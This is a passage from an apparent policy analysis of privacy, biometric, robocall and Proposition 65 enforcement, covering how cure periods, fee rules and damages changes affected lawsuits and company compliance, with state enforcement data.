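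The economic model assumed that a company will always cure once it gets a notice, but Sephora did not. A company that ignores the letter risks having to pay the penalty, F, and the cost of curing, K, if the AG follows up. If the chance of a follow-up is q, the expected cost of ignoring the letter is q(F + K), which is less than the cost of curing when q is below K/(F + K). With a penalty of $1.2 million, a company that would have to spend $5,000 on a new privacy policy saves money by curing if it sees even a 0.5% chance of a follow-up. A company that would lose $200,000 worth of advertising data saves money by curing only if it puts the chance above 14%. Both costs are illustrative, but the difference between them would explain why companies fix privacy policies after a letter more reliably than they change what they do with data.

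When he announced the settlement, Bonta said that more than 100 other businesses had received cure letters and that most recipients change their behaviour within thirty days. O'Connor and colleagues had counted 108 fewer apparent violators after about half a year among the 500 most popular websites alone, so many companies probably complied without a letter.

The office also sent new notices that day to businesses that seemed to be ignoring Global Privacy Control. These businesses were among the last to be guaranteed thirty days to cure violations, because the right to cure expired on 1 January 2023. Even after the notices and the publicity about Sephora, most of the sites that Tran and colleagues checked in July 2023 didn't say they honoured the signal.

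### Connecticut's three reports

Connecticut's privacy act took effect in July 2023. Until the end of 2024, the attorney general had to give a company sixty days to cure any violation the attorney general considered curable. Legislators also required the office to report how many notices it had sent, what they concerned and how many violations companies had cured.

The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General wrote in its *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024) that it had sent over a dozen cure notices in six months, ten of them about privacy policies. Some policies didn't mention people's rights under Connecticut law, some implied that people would have to pay to use those rights, and some had broken links.

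The office could not answer the third question. Several companies had updated their policies quickly, and some had made more improvements than the notice required. One company thought it was too small to be covered by the law but made the changes anyway because it hoped to grow. Other fixes were incomplete, and some policies raised new questions about what the company did with sensitive data. The office had to follow up on every matter, and it wrote that it was "difficult to say with certainty" how many companies had fully cured. Colorado's AI act will require similar counts from the state's attorney general, who may run into the same difficulty.

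Following up on cure notices takes staff. Connecticut's privacy section had grown from four lawyers to six by the time the act passed, and the same lawyers also reviewed about 1,800 data breach reports in 2023.

By April 2025 the results looked better. The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025) describes three "sweeps" (rounds of letters about the same kind of defect) that included more than two dozen cure notices about privacy policies. Nearly all the companies had taken steps to comply. Yet the office kept finding "glaring facial deficiencies" at other companies, including privacy policies that nobody had updated for years, although the act had been in force for 21 months. The notices seem to have worked on the companies that got them but to have had little effect on many others. Supporters of private lawsuits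 predict this pattern where an AG can reach only a few violators.

Some of the Connecticut cures changed more than the wording of a privacy policy. The office suspected that two telehealth companies were sending health information to Meta and Google through tracking tools, and it sent one of them a cure notice about how it obtained consent. The company changed its consent process and formally assessed the risks to patients' data. A car manufacturer that received a notice, by contrast, quickly rewrote its privacy policy to clarify which data it collected from customers and which from employees, while the office's wider inquiries into connected cars continued.

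TicketNetwork, a ticket seller, was the first company to pay a penalty. The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General wrote to it in November 2023 about a privacy policy that was barely readable, left out important rights and had request tools that didn't work. The company's sixty days to fix these problems ran out in January 2024, but it did not finish until December. In 2025 it agreed to pay $85,000, according to the office's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025*. It must also review its policy at least once a year, keep records of requests from Connecticut residents and report on them to the office.

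The calculation that may explain Sephora's delay doesn't fit TicketNetwork, because rewriting a policy and fixing some links is cheap. TicketNetwork may have been careless. The office complains in the same report that some businesses don't keep a working email address for privacy questions. The office also took more than a year after the deadline to reach a settlement, so the company may have thought that nobody was checking. By April 2025 TicketNetwork too had fixed its policy, so the office may be counting a company that was eleven months late when it says that nearly all companies had taken steps.

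Cure notices played a much smaller part in protecting minors. Since October 2024, companies in Connecticut have had to use reasonable care to avoid a heightened risk of harm to users under 18, and to assess those risks in writing. Legislators again asked for the number of notices and cures. The office reported two notices in the first year but gave no number of cures. It relied more on demands for information because many of the problems were complex, not visible on the page and "not easily 'fixed.'"

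The office described only one notice in detail. It went to a messaging app popular with teenagers and concerned the app's privacy policy and opt-outs. For harder problems, the office did its own testing. It ran a popular game on iPhones and Android phones and found software commonly used for targeted advertising. It is also investigating a chatbot company over design features that allegedly harmed minors.

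### Oregon's complaints and cure letters

Oregon's privacy act took effect in July 2024 with a thirty-day cure period. The state relied heavily on complaints from the public, but few of them led to a cure letter. People filed 214 complaints in the first year, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025). Only 130 concerned the act, and 39 of those involved organisations or data that the act exempts. From the remaining 91, the department opened and closed 38 cases by cure letter. Other complaints were duplicates, concerned companies that were too small for the act to cover or turned out to comply, or led to cases that were still open.

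The Oregon Department of Justice closed cases faster as the end of the cure period approached. It had closed 21 cases after six months, according to Mondaq's *Oregon's Privacy Law*, and 38 after twelve. The department told legislators that the total was more than 70 by the end of 2025, which means it closed at least 33 in the last six months, compared with 17 in the six months before. The later total may include cases that didn't involve a cure letter. The department also said that companies had generally been receptive and quick to act, and that it had "focused on facial violations", meaning defects anyone can see by reading the page.

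The largest group of complaints in the first year, 77 of the 214, concerned the right to have data deleted. Nobody can check whether a company honors that right by looking at its website. The department found that some companies told customers to delete their data themselves through their account settings, which removed what customers could see but left marketing profiles and shopping patterns in the company's systems. People without an account often had no way to request deletion.

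Oregon was also the first state to let people request a list of the specific companies that had received their data. A company has to track its disclosures to answer properly, so updating its privacy policy isn't enough. More than a year after the act took effect, the department reported that many of the companies people complained about still failed this duty in some way. Nineteen complaints described companies that claimed to offer the list but mishandled requests.

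### How far to trust the reports

All three offices reported on their own work, and an AG has an interest in showing that a law gets results. The reports show some signs of candour, since Connecticut admitted that it couldn't count its cures, and both Connecticut and Oregon described continuing violations. But the offices rarely name the companies that cured, so outsiders can't check the reported cures.

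The letters also went mostly to companies with problems visible on their websites, which are the easiest to find and fix. A high cure rate for missing links and outdated policies doesn't show how often companies that ignore deletion requests would comply. If an office sent 90 letters about wording and 10 about hidden data sales, and companies fixed 95% of the first kind and 30% of the second, it could report that 88 or 89 of 100 companies had complied.

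None of the reports describes a routine check of companies a year or so after they cured. Sephora and TicketNetwork, which failed to cure, had to review their own compliance and report to the AG, but the reports mention no such terms for companies that cured on time. California's second letter to the classified-advertising site shows that an office sometimes looked at a fix before closing a case, but it does not show whether the fix lasted. The reports therefore support the prediction that companies usually fix what a notice names, but they do not test the prediction about relapses.

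The regulators' reports also have no comparison group, and some companies would have updated their policies anyway as other states passed similar laws. Connecticut could have measured the effect of its letters with little extra work. In the autumn of 2024 it sent cure notices to companies whose cookie banners made it easier to accept tracking than to refuse it, and it had already identified more companies for a second round. If the state had checked both groups after sixty days, before sending the second round, the difference between them would have given an estimate of the letters' effect.

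Complaint numbers are no substitute. Oregon received 110 complaints in its first six months, while Connecticut, with a slightly smaller population, received just over 30 in a similar period. Oregon had run a large public information campaign, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Before and after the sunsets

| State | Cure period | What happened while it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
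| California | 30 days, until the end of 2022 | First public penalty after almost 26 months | Frequent public enforcement |
| Connecticut | 60 days, until the end of 2024 | Over two dozen notices about privacy policies, no penalties | First penalty, over a notice from 2023; more warning letters |
| Oregon | 30 days, until the end of 2025 | More than 70 cases closed | Investigations that need not start with a cure letter |

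Enforcement became more visible in California after the right to cure expired. *Lessons Learned 3 Years After First CCPA Enforcement Action* (Andres, 2025) describes a "steady stream" of cases since the Sephora case. The state also has a second enforcer, the California Privacy Protection Agency, whose orders appear in its *Board decisions*. In March 2025 the agency found that Honda's website let visitors accept all cookies with one click but required at least two to refuse them. Under the old rules, Honda could have fixed such a defect within thirty days of a notice and owed nothing.

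The end of the cure periods is only one possible reason enforcement grew. In all three states, the right to cure ended on the day new duties began. California's amended privacy law took effect on 1 January 2023. Connecticut began requiring companies to honour opt-out signals from browsers on 1 January 2025, and Oregon did the same a year later, when it also banned the sale of precise location data. Companies then had more duties to meet and regulators had more experience, so enforcement would probably have grown even if the cure periods had continued.

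Connecticut kept sending warnings after its cure period ended. In August 2025, eight months later, its attorney general joined those of California and Colorado in writing to businesses that seemed to be ignoring browser opt-out signals. The letters asked for immediate compliance, and the cases were still open when Connecticut published its report. This weakens the argument that companies would have no chance to fix honest mistakes without a statutory right to cure. Without that right, though, they lose the certainty that a fix will end the matter.

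Connecticut's enforcement of its older data breach law shows how such a system can develop. Companies have to report a breach within sixty days, and the office sent 63 warning letters to late companies in 2025. It has also started to demand money. The accounting firm Horne paid $15,000 after telling people about a breach more than two years late, and Omni Healthcare paid $105,000 after waiting over fourteen months to report one that affected 330 residents. A first late report may therefore bring only a warning letter, but it could also bring a penalty. The office has told companies that another late report after a warning could count as a wilful violation and bring a higher penalty.

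Oregon's experience is the most recent. Shortly before its cure period expired, the Oregon Department of Justice's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* (2025) warned that the department might start to use civil investigative demands, as Texas can under its AI law. Stoel Rives' *Oregon Privacy Compliance in 2026*, published about eight months after the expiry, reports that the department now opens investigations on its own initiative, sometimes with automated scanning tools. The law firm says most of the work still concerns incomplete notices, broken forms and missing options, but that the department also pursues companies that fail to delete internal marketing profiles when consumers request deletion. It gives the maximum penalty as $7,500 per violation but does not mention any company that has paid a penalty.

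Companies were apparently still evading opt-outs in 2026. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon asked several state regulators to act together against companies that selectively ignore people's requests, according to Law360's *Wyden Presses States To Tackle Data Privacy Law Evasion*.

The largest recent privacy settlement involving Oregon is weak evidence about the effect of the sunset. In October 2026 General Motors agreed to pay $220 million to settle allegations by 36 attorneys general, led by Oregon and Washington, that it had sold data on people's driving and location. Some of the data reached insurers, who used it to set premiums. The programme ran from 2016 to 2024, so most of it predates Oregon's privacy act. But the terms show what an AG can get from a full investigation. Connecticut's cure notice led a car manufacturer to clarify its privacy policy, whereas the settlement requires GM to get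 drivers' express consent before it collects or shares their driving and location data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026).

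## What happened when fee and damages rules changed

Courts and legislatures sometimes change what plaintiffs or their lawyers can collect without changing what companies must do. These changes come closest to an experiment on the incentives behind private lawsuits. Two good examples are a 2001 Supreme Court ruling on lawyers' fees and a 2024 amendment to Illinois's biometric privacy law. A 2021 ruling on robocalls is a weaker test because it also narrowed what the law forbids. Changing what plaintiffs or their lawyers can collect can affect how many people sue, which cases they bring and how companies behave, but researchers have mostly counted the lawsuits.

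### How courts calculate a fee

Under most fee clauses, a judge multiplies the hours the lawyer reasonably spent on the case by a reasonable hourly rate. The lawyer has to prove the rate. According to the civil liberties group NYCLU, her own sworn statement isn't enough, and she needs evidence of what local lawyers of similar skill and experience charge for similar work. In the counselling example, the lawyer claimed 60 hours at $400, or $24,000. If the judge thought ten of those hours were unnecessary and found that comparable lawyers charge $350, the lawyer would get $17,500.

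In *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992), the Supreme Court stopped federal judges from increasing a winning lawyer's fee award to compensate for the risk of losing. Some states allow such increases under their own fee laws, and Carroll's *Compensation for Risk* (2019) examines the difference. A lawyer who wins 70% of her cases and is paid only when she wins would need judges to multiply each award by about 1.43 to average her normal rate.

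Judges check a lawyer's hours only when they award the fee, so nobody has to check them in a private settlement. The lawyer in the Acheson Hotels litigation asked for $10,000 in fees per case. At $400 an hour, that would mean 25 hours of work on a boilerplate complaint.

### Fee clauses and the number of lawsuits

The political scientist Sean Farhang has done the best-known statistical work on whether fee and damages clauses lead to lawsuits. *The Litigation State* reports that private parties filed 97% of the 1.65 million lawsuits to enforce federal laws over a decade. Farhang argues that Congress wanted private parties to enforce its laws, partly because it didn't trust presidents who opposed those laws to do so.

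Burbank and Farhang's *Rights and Retrenchment* compares two trends from 1933 to 2014. One is the total number of provisions in federal law that make defendants pay plaintiffs' legal fees or that increase damages, and the other is the rate of private lawsuits under federal statutes. Both rose steeply from the late 1960s.

The match is suggestive, but a running total falls only when Congress repeals something, so it will track almost anything else that grew over those decades. Congress may also put fee clauses in the laws that people most want to use. Lemos's *Special Incentives to Sue* challenges the standard prediction with evidence that fee clauses and extra damages don't dependably produce more lawsuits. Where they do, she argues, judges can turn against the rights Congress meant to promote. New York's federal judges may have reacted this way when they became stricter about standing in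 website cases.

Members of Congress from both parties seem to expect fee-shifting clauses to work. In *A New (Republican) Litigation State?*, Burbank and Farhang (2021) examined bills from 1989 to 2018 that combined a private right of action with fee-shifting for plaintiffs. They found that the parties' proposals no longer fit the assumption that Democrats are far more likely to favour such suits.

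### *Buckhannon* and the late fix

Since *Buckhannon* (2001), a defendant that changes its conduct before judgment usually owes the plaintiff's lawyers nothing. Suppose a state agency has an unlawful policy that would cost $50,000 to change. A public-interest group sues, and its lawyers do 300 hours of work, worth $120,000, before judgment. Under the old catalyst theory, which awarded fees when a lawsuit prompted the change, the agency would have paid $170,000 in total whether it changed the policy before judgment or lost. Now it pays $170,000 if it loses but only $50,000 if it changes the policy before judgment.

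This works like a cure period that lasts as long as the lawsuit. The agency still has to pay its own lawyers, so waiting makes sense mainly for defendants that gain from the delay or think the plaintiff will run out of money. Albiston and Nielsen (2007), in *The Procedural Attack on Civil Rights*, call the tactic "strategic capitulation". If half of the defendants that would have lost give in just in time, the plaintiff's lawyer in the earlier example averages $140 an hour instead of $280.

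The Supreme Court's majority doubted that defendants would often do this. It also called the worry that plaintiffs would stop bringing good but expensive cases "entirely speculative". Albiston and Nielsen tested both assumptions with a telephone survey in 2004. They drew a random sample from a list of 4,588 organisations and narrowed it to those that used litigation and employed at least one lawyer. They got answers from 221, a response rate of 82%.

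Of these groups, 35% said that *Buckhannon* had made it harder to pursue their goals, and only one said it had made it easier. Many of the rest stood to lose little from the ruling, since a quarter of those reporting no effect got none of their budget from fees, and others mostly defended clients against evictions or debt claims.

Albiston and Nielsen then used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each characteristic of a group changes the odds of a given answer while holding the others constant. Groups working on civil rights, the environment or poverty had more than ten times the odds of reporting harm. Groups hurt by the Court's rulings on sovereign immunity, which generally stop people from claiming damages from states, had more than seven times the odds. (The article says these groups were seven or ten times "more likely" to report harm, which overstates the difference. If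 20% of other groups reported harm, seven times the odds would mean 64%, or about three times as many.)

The pattern fits the theory. A claim for damages survives a late fix, so a defendant can escape most easily when the plaintiff can seek only an injunction. But the immunity measure is itself based on complaints about the Supreme Court, and groups that blame the Court for one problem may be more likely to blame it for another.

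Several groups said they had become less willing to settle without a court order because they needed the fees to pay their staff. Others said they took fewer cases or had trouble finding outside lawyers. The reluctance to settle could help in one way, because a federal court can enforce an agreement it has approved but often can't enforce a private one. In the settlement model, a company repairs its website only if it expects someone to check, so *Buckhannon* may have led to fewer cases but more durable results. The survey has no data on whether the results lasted.

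Albiston and Nielsen didn't estimate the size of the effect, because they didn't ask how much money or how many clients each group had lost. They suggested comparing states that kept the catalyst theory with states that dropped it. California kept it for its own fee laws, and so did a New Jersey appeals court. The Supreme Court went further in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), holding that a plaintiff who wins only a preliminary injunction before the defendant reforms can't collect fees either.

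Among the AI laws, California's SB 53 looks the most vulnerable to defendants who fix a violation after being sued, because its whistleblowers can win only an injunction and fees. They might still collect fees in state court under the catalyst theory. A chatbot operator sued under SB 243 has less to gain from a late fix, because the user can still pursue the $1,000 claim.

### Illinois's biometric privacy law

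Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. A company must say in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get written consent. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. An "aggrieved" person can sue without giving notice first. She can claim attorney's fees and the greater of her actual damages or a fixed sum of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

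Hardly anyone sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law in its first eight years. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (January 2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had scanned her 14-year-old son's fingerprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she didn't need to show any harm beyond the violation itself. In February 2023, the court gave plaintiffs five years to sue. Two weeks later, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, it held that every scan was a separate violation, which increased the damages plaintiffs could seek.

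Together, the 2023 rulings greatly increased potential damages. A worker who clocks in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year makes 2,500 scans in five years. At $1,000 per scan, she could in theory claim $2.5 million, and a hundred such workers could claim $250 million. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for the same kind of scan by the same company. The hundred workers could then claim $100,000 in total, or perhaps twice that if the company had also passed their fingerprints to someone else.

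| Year | What a plaintiff without a provable loss could claim | New BIPA lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Disputed | 57 |
| 2022 | $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, with no ruling on whether each scan counts | 362 |
| 2023 | The same for every scan, from February | 417 |
| 2024 | One recovery per person, from August | 427 |
| 2025 | One recovery per person | 150 |

The figures from 2022 onwards come from *DMCAR Trend #4* (2026) by Maatman and Riley, who defend companies in class actions at the law firm Duane Morris. The 2017 figure comes from the news site Legal Newsline, which also reports the 2025 drop as an impossible "nearly 185%"; the correct figure is 65%. Other trackers report different totals but also show a drop. *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (Lexology, 2025) analysed court dockets and found a 59% drop, according to Lewis Brisbois, a law firm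 whose partner was interviewed for the article.

The earlier rise in BIPA lawsuits is harder to attribute to *Rosenbach*. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) found 12 BIPA cases in federal courts in 2018 and 173 in 2020. But lawsuits had already jumped from about two a year to 57 in 2017, and companies were installing more fingerprint clocks and face scanners throughout the period.

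The 2024 amendment is a cleaner test because it left the duties unchanged. In April 2026, a federal appeals court applied the new limit to pending cases in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains that the court did so because the legislature had rewritten only the section on damages. The drop in 2025 came before that ruling, when plaintiffs suing over older scans could still hope for the larger sums.

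The main rival explanation for the drop is that companies had started to comply. A lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal (2025) expected lawsuits to keep falling for that reason. Compliance probably contributed, but it can't easily explain a 65% drop in one year. A company that got its first consent forms in 2024 could still be sued over scans from 2020, so the number of possible defendants should have shrunk slowly. Filings had also grown every year since 2022, even though any employer with a lawyer should have known about the law by then.

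The size of the drop is puzzling. *Cothron* multiplied potential damages by thousands, yet lawsuits rose by only 15% that year. Undoing it should have returned them to about 362, but they fell to 150. One reason may be that lawyers had been threatening companies with damages for every scan before the court endorsed the idea, so the amendment removed more of the incentive to sue than *Cothron* had added. Another may be that plaintiffs' lawyers moved to other cases. Maatman and Riley report that many switched to California's wiretapping law, which allows $5,000 per violation, to sue over tracking tools on websites. Thousands of people brought such claims in 2025, and many more sent demand letters that never reached a court.

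The amendment left BIPA's fee clause in place, so a lawyer who won a small case could still bill for every hour. Most of the suits disappeared anyway, which suggests that lawyers had been filing for a share of a large settlement rather than for hourly fees. SB 1119, which offers harmed children actual damages and fees but no fixed sum, may therefore attract few lawyers. The ADA website cases show that fees can sustain thousands of suits, but these cases take much less work than a class action and often include a state claim for damages.

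The amendment also seems to have changed who gets sued. Sidley's *Biometric Litigation Risks Endure Even Post BIPA Amendment* (2024) predicted that lawyers would look for companies that scan large numbers of people, because damages are now counted once per person. An employer with forty workers now risks about $40,000 for negligence, while a company that scans a million people once each risks as much as it did under *Cothron*. Pierson's *Illinois' Newly Tamed Biometric Privacy Law Still Has Teeth* (2026) reported a surge of new class actions against companies including Microsoft and Walmart.

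In *Cothron*, the Illinois Supreme Court decided how to count violations, a question SB 243 leaves open. Illinois employers had waited fifteen years for an answer, and the legislature reversed it eighteen months later.

### Whether companies stopped scanning

The lawsuit counts don't show how many companies obtained consent, removed their scanners or left Illinois. The best evidence on conduct concerns a few large companies. *Legal Case Against Ring's Face Recognition Feature* (2025), an article by the digital rights group EFF, notes that Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit and shut down the tool that recognised faces in users' photos. The lawsuit probably wasn't Facebook's only reason for shutting down the tool, but the company did end the practice rather than just reword a policy.

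Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, provides a better comparison because it treated states differently. In 2025 it announced a feature that scans everyone who comes to the door and compares them with faces the owner has saved. A company can't easily get written consent from every delivery driver, and Ring said it would not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon. EFF asked about Washington and the roughly sixteen other states that require consent for sensitive data, and Ring (2025) replied in writing only that customers should follow the law. In a forum thread, *Friendly Faces*, a customer describes similar restrictions on Wyze cameras that also cover Quebec.

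Ring seems to have avoided places where it expected enforcement, rather than every place with a relevant law. Washington has had a biometric law since 2017, but the state has never enforced it, according to EFF. A newer Washington law lets individuals sue, but that apparently wasn't enough to make Ring avoid the state. Ring did avoid Texas, although only the state's attorney general can enforce its biometric law. Texas collected $1.4 billion from Meta and $1.375 billion from Google in cases that involved face recognition. A public enforcer that brings cases of that size can therefore deter a large company as effectively as private plaintiffs can.

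Ring made its decision more than a year after Illinois cut damages, which is consistent with what a company could still owe if it scanned many different people. The smaller employers who made up most BIPA defendants could comply much more cheaply, and keep their fingerprint clocks, by giving each worker a consent form and publishing a deletion schedule. This changes little for a worker who can't afford to refuse.

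### Robocalls after *Duguid*

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 federal law, lets people claim up to $1,500 for each unlawful call or text. Among other things, it restricts calls to mobile phones from an "autodialer". Some courts had applied that term to any system that dials automatically from a stored list. In *Facebook v. Duguid*, decided on 1 April 2021, the Supreme Court limited the term to equipment that can generate random or sequential numbers, which few companies use.

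Brennan, Sura and colleagues (2021), in *Turning the TCPA Tide*, counted 975 federal TCPA lawsuits in the six months before the *Duguid* ruling and 674 in the six months after, a drop of 31%. They wrote for the Institute for Legal Reform, which wants fewer such suits, but their state figures allow a check on the ruling's effect. Federal appeals courts in the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, and the Eleventh, which includes Florida, had already adopted the narrow definition. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, had used a very broad one, so *Duguid* should have mattered most there.

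| States, grouped by federal appeals court | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit, broad definition before *Duguid* | 360 | 215 | −40% |
| Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, narrow definition before *Duguid* | 225 | 167 | −26% |
| All others | 390 | 292 | −25% |

Lawsuits fell by about a quarter even where the ruling hardly changed the law, so much of the national drop probably had other causes. If suits in the Ninth Circuit states had also fallen by 26%, there would have been about 52 more of them than there were. Florida complicates the comparison because its own robocall law took effect that summer and may have drawn some cases away from the federal one. But Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Year End Report Reveals Continuing Trend* (2023) also suggests other causes. In 2022 TCPA suits fell by 10.8%, while suits under the federal debt-collection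 law, which *Duguid* didn't change, fell by 31.3%.

The decline in TCPA suits didn't last. *Expanding Litigation Pathways* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2024), another report for the Institute for Legal Reform, counted 2,427 federal suits in 2020, 1,428 in 2022 and 1,534 in 2023. National Law Review's *TCPA Class Action Filings Explode* (2025) reported 2,788 suits in 2024. CompliancePoint's *TCPA Litigation Trends 2025* (2026) shows the jump a year later, with 1,641 suits in 2024 and 2,628 in 2025. The last two sources differ on timing, but both report a yearly total above the 2020 count, which predates *Duguid*.

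Lawyers had moved to parts of the law that don't depend on the equipment. Brown and colleagues found that about 1,500 of the 1,534 suits in 2023 included a claim under the do-not-call rules. Brennan and colleagues found that eight of the ten busiest firms before the ruling were still among the ten busiest six months later. The top ten firms' share of cases fell from 55% in 2020 to 50% in 2023. Limiting what plaintiffs could claim did not concentrate the remaining cases among fewer firms, contrary to what Bagenstos's theory would suggest, although *Duguid* removed some claims without changing the award for each call.

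The TCPA has fixed damages but no fee clause. The defence lawyer who writes TCPAWorld (2025) argues that consumer lawyers can earn large fees under it only by settling for a whole class. In Brown and colleagues' figures for 2023, 57% of TCPA suits were class actions, compared with 9% under the debt-collection law and 3% under the credit-reporting law, which both have fee clauses. A legislator who removes a fee clause to discourage lawsuits may therefore get fewer individual claims and larger class actions.

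There is much less evidence about callers' behaviour. After the ruling, the National Consumer Law Center predicted a dramatic increase in unwanted automated calls and texts in *What Has the U.S. Supreme Court Done?* (2021). Complaints about unwanted texts to the FCC, the federal telephone regulator, rose from about 14,000 in 2020 to 15,300 in 2021, but they had already more than doubled the year before the ruling. Brown and colleagues note that robocalls in Florida grew from 3.75 billion in 2020 to 4.39 billion in 2023 despite the state's new law. They concede that the connection is hard to establish and give no figures for other states.

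Total call volumes are a poor measure anyway, because they include calls from scammers whom plaintiffs can't find or collect from. PIRG, a consumer group, reports in *Update good news bad news robocalls fall robotexts soar* that scam robocalls have halved while spam texts have grown more than tenfold as criminals changed methods. A better test would compare how often identifiable companies called people on the do-not-call list before and after the ruling, but none of these counts separates those calls from the rest.

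## What happens when private plaintiffs must give notice first

Legislators who want fewer lawsuits can require plaintiffs to notify the company in writing and wait before suing, without changing damages or fees. Environmental, labour and privacy laws already have this requirement, and business groups want to add it to the ADA. Depending on the law, a company that fixes the problem during the waiting period may avoid the lawsuit entirely or may still owe penalties for violations before it received the notice.

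### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires a business with ten or more employees to give a clear warning before it knowingly exposes anyone to a chemical on a state list of about 900 substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Like the chatbot notice in SB 243, the warning is a required disclosure. The penalty is up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and a private enforcer can sue "in the public interest" without having been harmed. The business has to prove that an exposure was too small to need a warning, so bringing a case costs little compared with defending one.

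The plaintiff first sends a notice, with evidence for the claim, to the business, the attorney general and local prosecutors. The plaintiff can sue after sixty days unless a public prosecutor has already started a case and is pursuing it diligently. The wait mainly gives prosecutors time to take over. A business that adds a warning on the tenth day avoids new penalties but still owes them for earlier exposures.

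A real cure exists only for some missing signs. Under a 2013 amendment, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026), the enforcer must wait fourteen days when the missing sign concerns alcohol served on the premises, chemicals that form when a restaurant cooks food, tobacco smoke, or exhaust fumes in car parks. A business that posts the sign in that time and pays a small fixed penalty, originally $500, can't be sued by a private enforcer. LexBlog reports that notices to restaurants about alcohol still increased in 2024.

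The California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2018* lists 829 settlements worth $35.2 million, of which 77.5% went to lawyers' fees and costs and 17.1% to civil penalties. The shares varied widely between enforcers.

| Enforcer, 2018 | Settlements | Average settlement | Share for fees and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological Alliance | 125 | $13,500 | 93% |
| Clients of Brodsky & Smith | 147 | $19,700 | 92% |
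| Clients of the Chanler Group | 136 | $26,000 | 88% |
| Environmental Research Center | 47 | $93,000 | 55% |
| Center for Environmental Health | 56 | $130,500 | 70% |

The law firms Brodsky & Smith and the Chanler Group handled more than a third of the settlements. Even a small case takes some work, so fees use up most of a small settlement. A high fee percentage therefore doesn't mean that a lawyer earned more from each case. Ecological Alliance's lawyers collected about $12,600 per settlement, and those for the Center for Environmental Health collected about $91,000.

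The totals have since grown. The California Chamber of Commerce's briefing *Proposition 65* (2025), which uses the state Attorney General's data, reports more than 890 settlements worth over $26 million in 2022 and more than 1,300 worth $101.5 million in 2024. The average settlement rose from about $30,000 to about $78,000, so a few very large settlements may account for much of the growth. The briefing doesn't report how much went to lawyers, and the yearly summaries listed in the Attorney General's *Annual Settlement Reports* stop at 2019. Enforcers sent 404 new and amended notices in one month, according to Keller and Heckman's *December 2025 Bounty Hunter Plaintiff Claims*, and Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) counted more than 2,600 partway through 2026.

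### Whether products changed

Critics of Proposition 65 cite the fee figures, while its supporters have better evidence of changed behaviour than exists for website lawsuits. Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues interviewed people at 32 large manufacturers and retailers, according to the Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025). The Food Packaging Forum's *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision making, research shows* reports that in 78% of cases the interviewees said they had reformulated products because of the law, and that 41% did not simply reduce the chemical to the level at which no warning is needed.

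Ohayon told The Spokesman-Review that companies wanted to avoid putting a cancer label on their products and to protect themselves from lawsuits. The label makes settling without fixing the problem less attractive than it is in website cases. A manufacturer that settles a Proposition 65 case by adding a label has to show the warning to every customer, so it may prefer to pay for a new ingredient.

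The interviews are limited evidence because the companies are anonymous and interviewees may overstate how responsibly their companies behaved. Scientific American reports that the companies included top-earning brands and leading makers of green cleaning products, which can afford to reformulate. A small importer that gets a notice about a single product might just pay and add a label.

Measurements of people's exposure are harder to exaggerate. The Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* reports that exposure to specific chemicals fell in California and across the country after the state listed them. Kristin Knox, the study's lead author, attributes the national decline partly to Proposition 65. That is plausible because few manufacturers make a separate product for California, but if the law changed products nationwide, there are no unaffected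 states to use for comparison. Federal rules and bad publicity could also have caused some of the decline.

Some reformulations led to new claims over the replacement chemical. Many manufacturers replaced bisphenol A (BPA) with a close relative, bisphenol S (BPS), in products such as receipt paper. California then listed BPS too. BPS became subject to penalties at the end of 2024 and accounted for nearly a fifth of the following year's notices, according to LexBlog's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026). Two enforcers have sued hundreds of companies over it. These lawsuits may push companies towards safer paper, but the companies were complying with the rule when they chose BPS.

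The AG reviews private settlements and has objected to several that did little for the public. The California State Assembly's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) describes one that let mercury exposure from Bumble Bee's products increase without any warning and another that put warnings about propane tanks where consumers would never see them. Judges approved both over the AG's objections. It also describes a case against Amazon in which the judge agreed with the AG that the fees were too high, but this delayed the rest of the settlement while the parties renegotiated.

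AB 2577, which the AG sponsored, would let a judge approve the warning or reformulation immediately and decide the fees later. The judge would also have to find that the settlement benefits the public. The Assembly passed the bill 77–0, and the Senate was considering it in June 2026. The June version wouldn't stop a company from choosing the cheapest remedy, because it presumes a public benefit if the settlement adds a missing warning.

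The law can also reward lawsuits over warnings that the public may not need. Enforcers filed more than 100 lawsuits in 2025 over diethanolamine, an ingredient in some cosmetics. A trade association argued in federal court that requiring cancer warnings for it violates the First Amendment, and in June 2026 the AG agreed to a judgment in the association's favour, according to Greenberg Traurig. This is the overenforcement that Landes and Posner warned about, and the sixty-day notice period did not prevent it.

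### Clean Water Act suits

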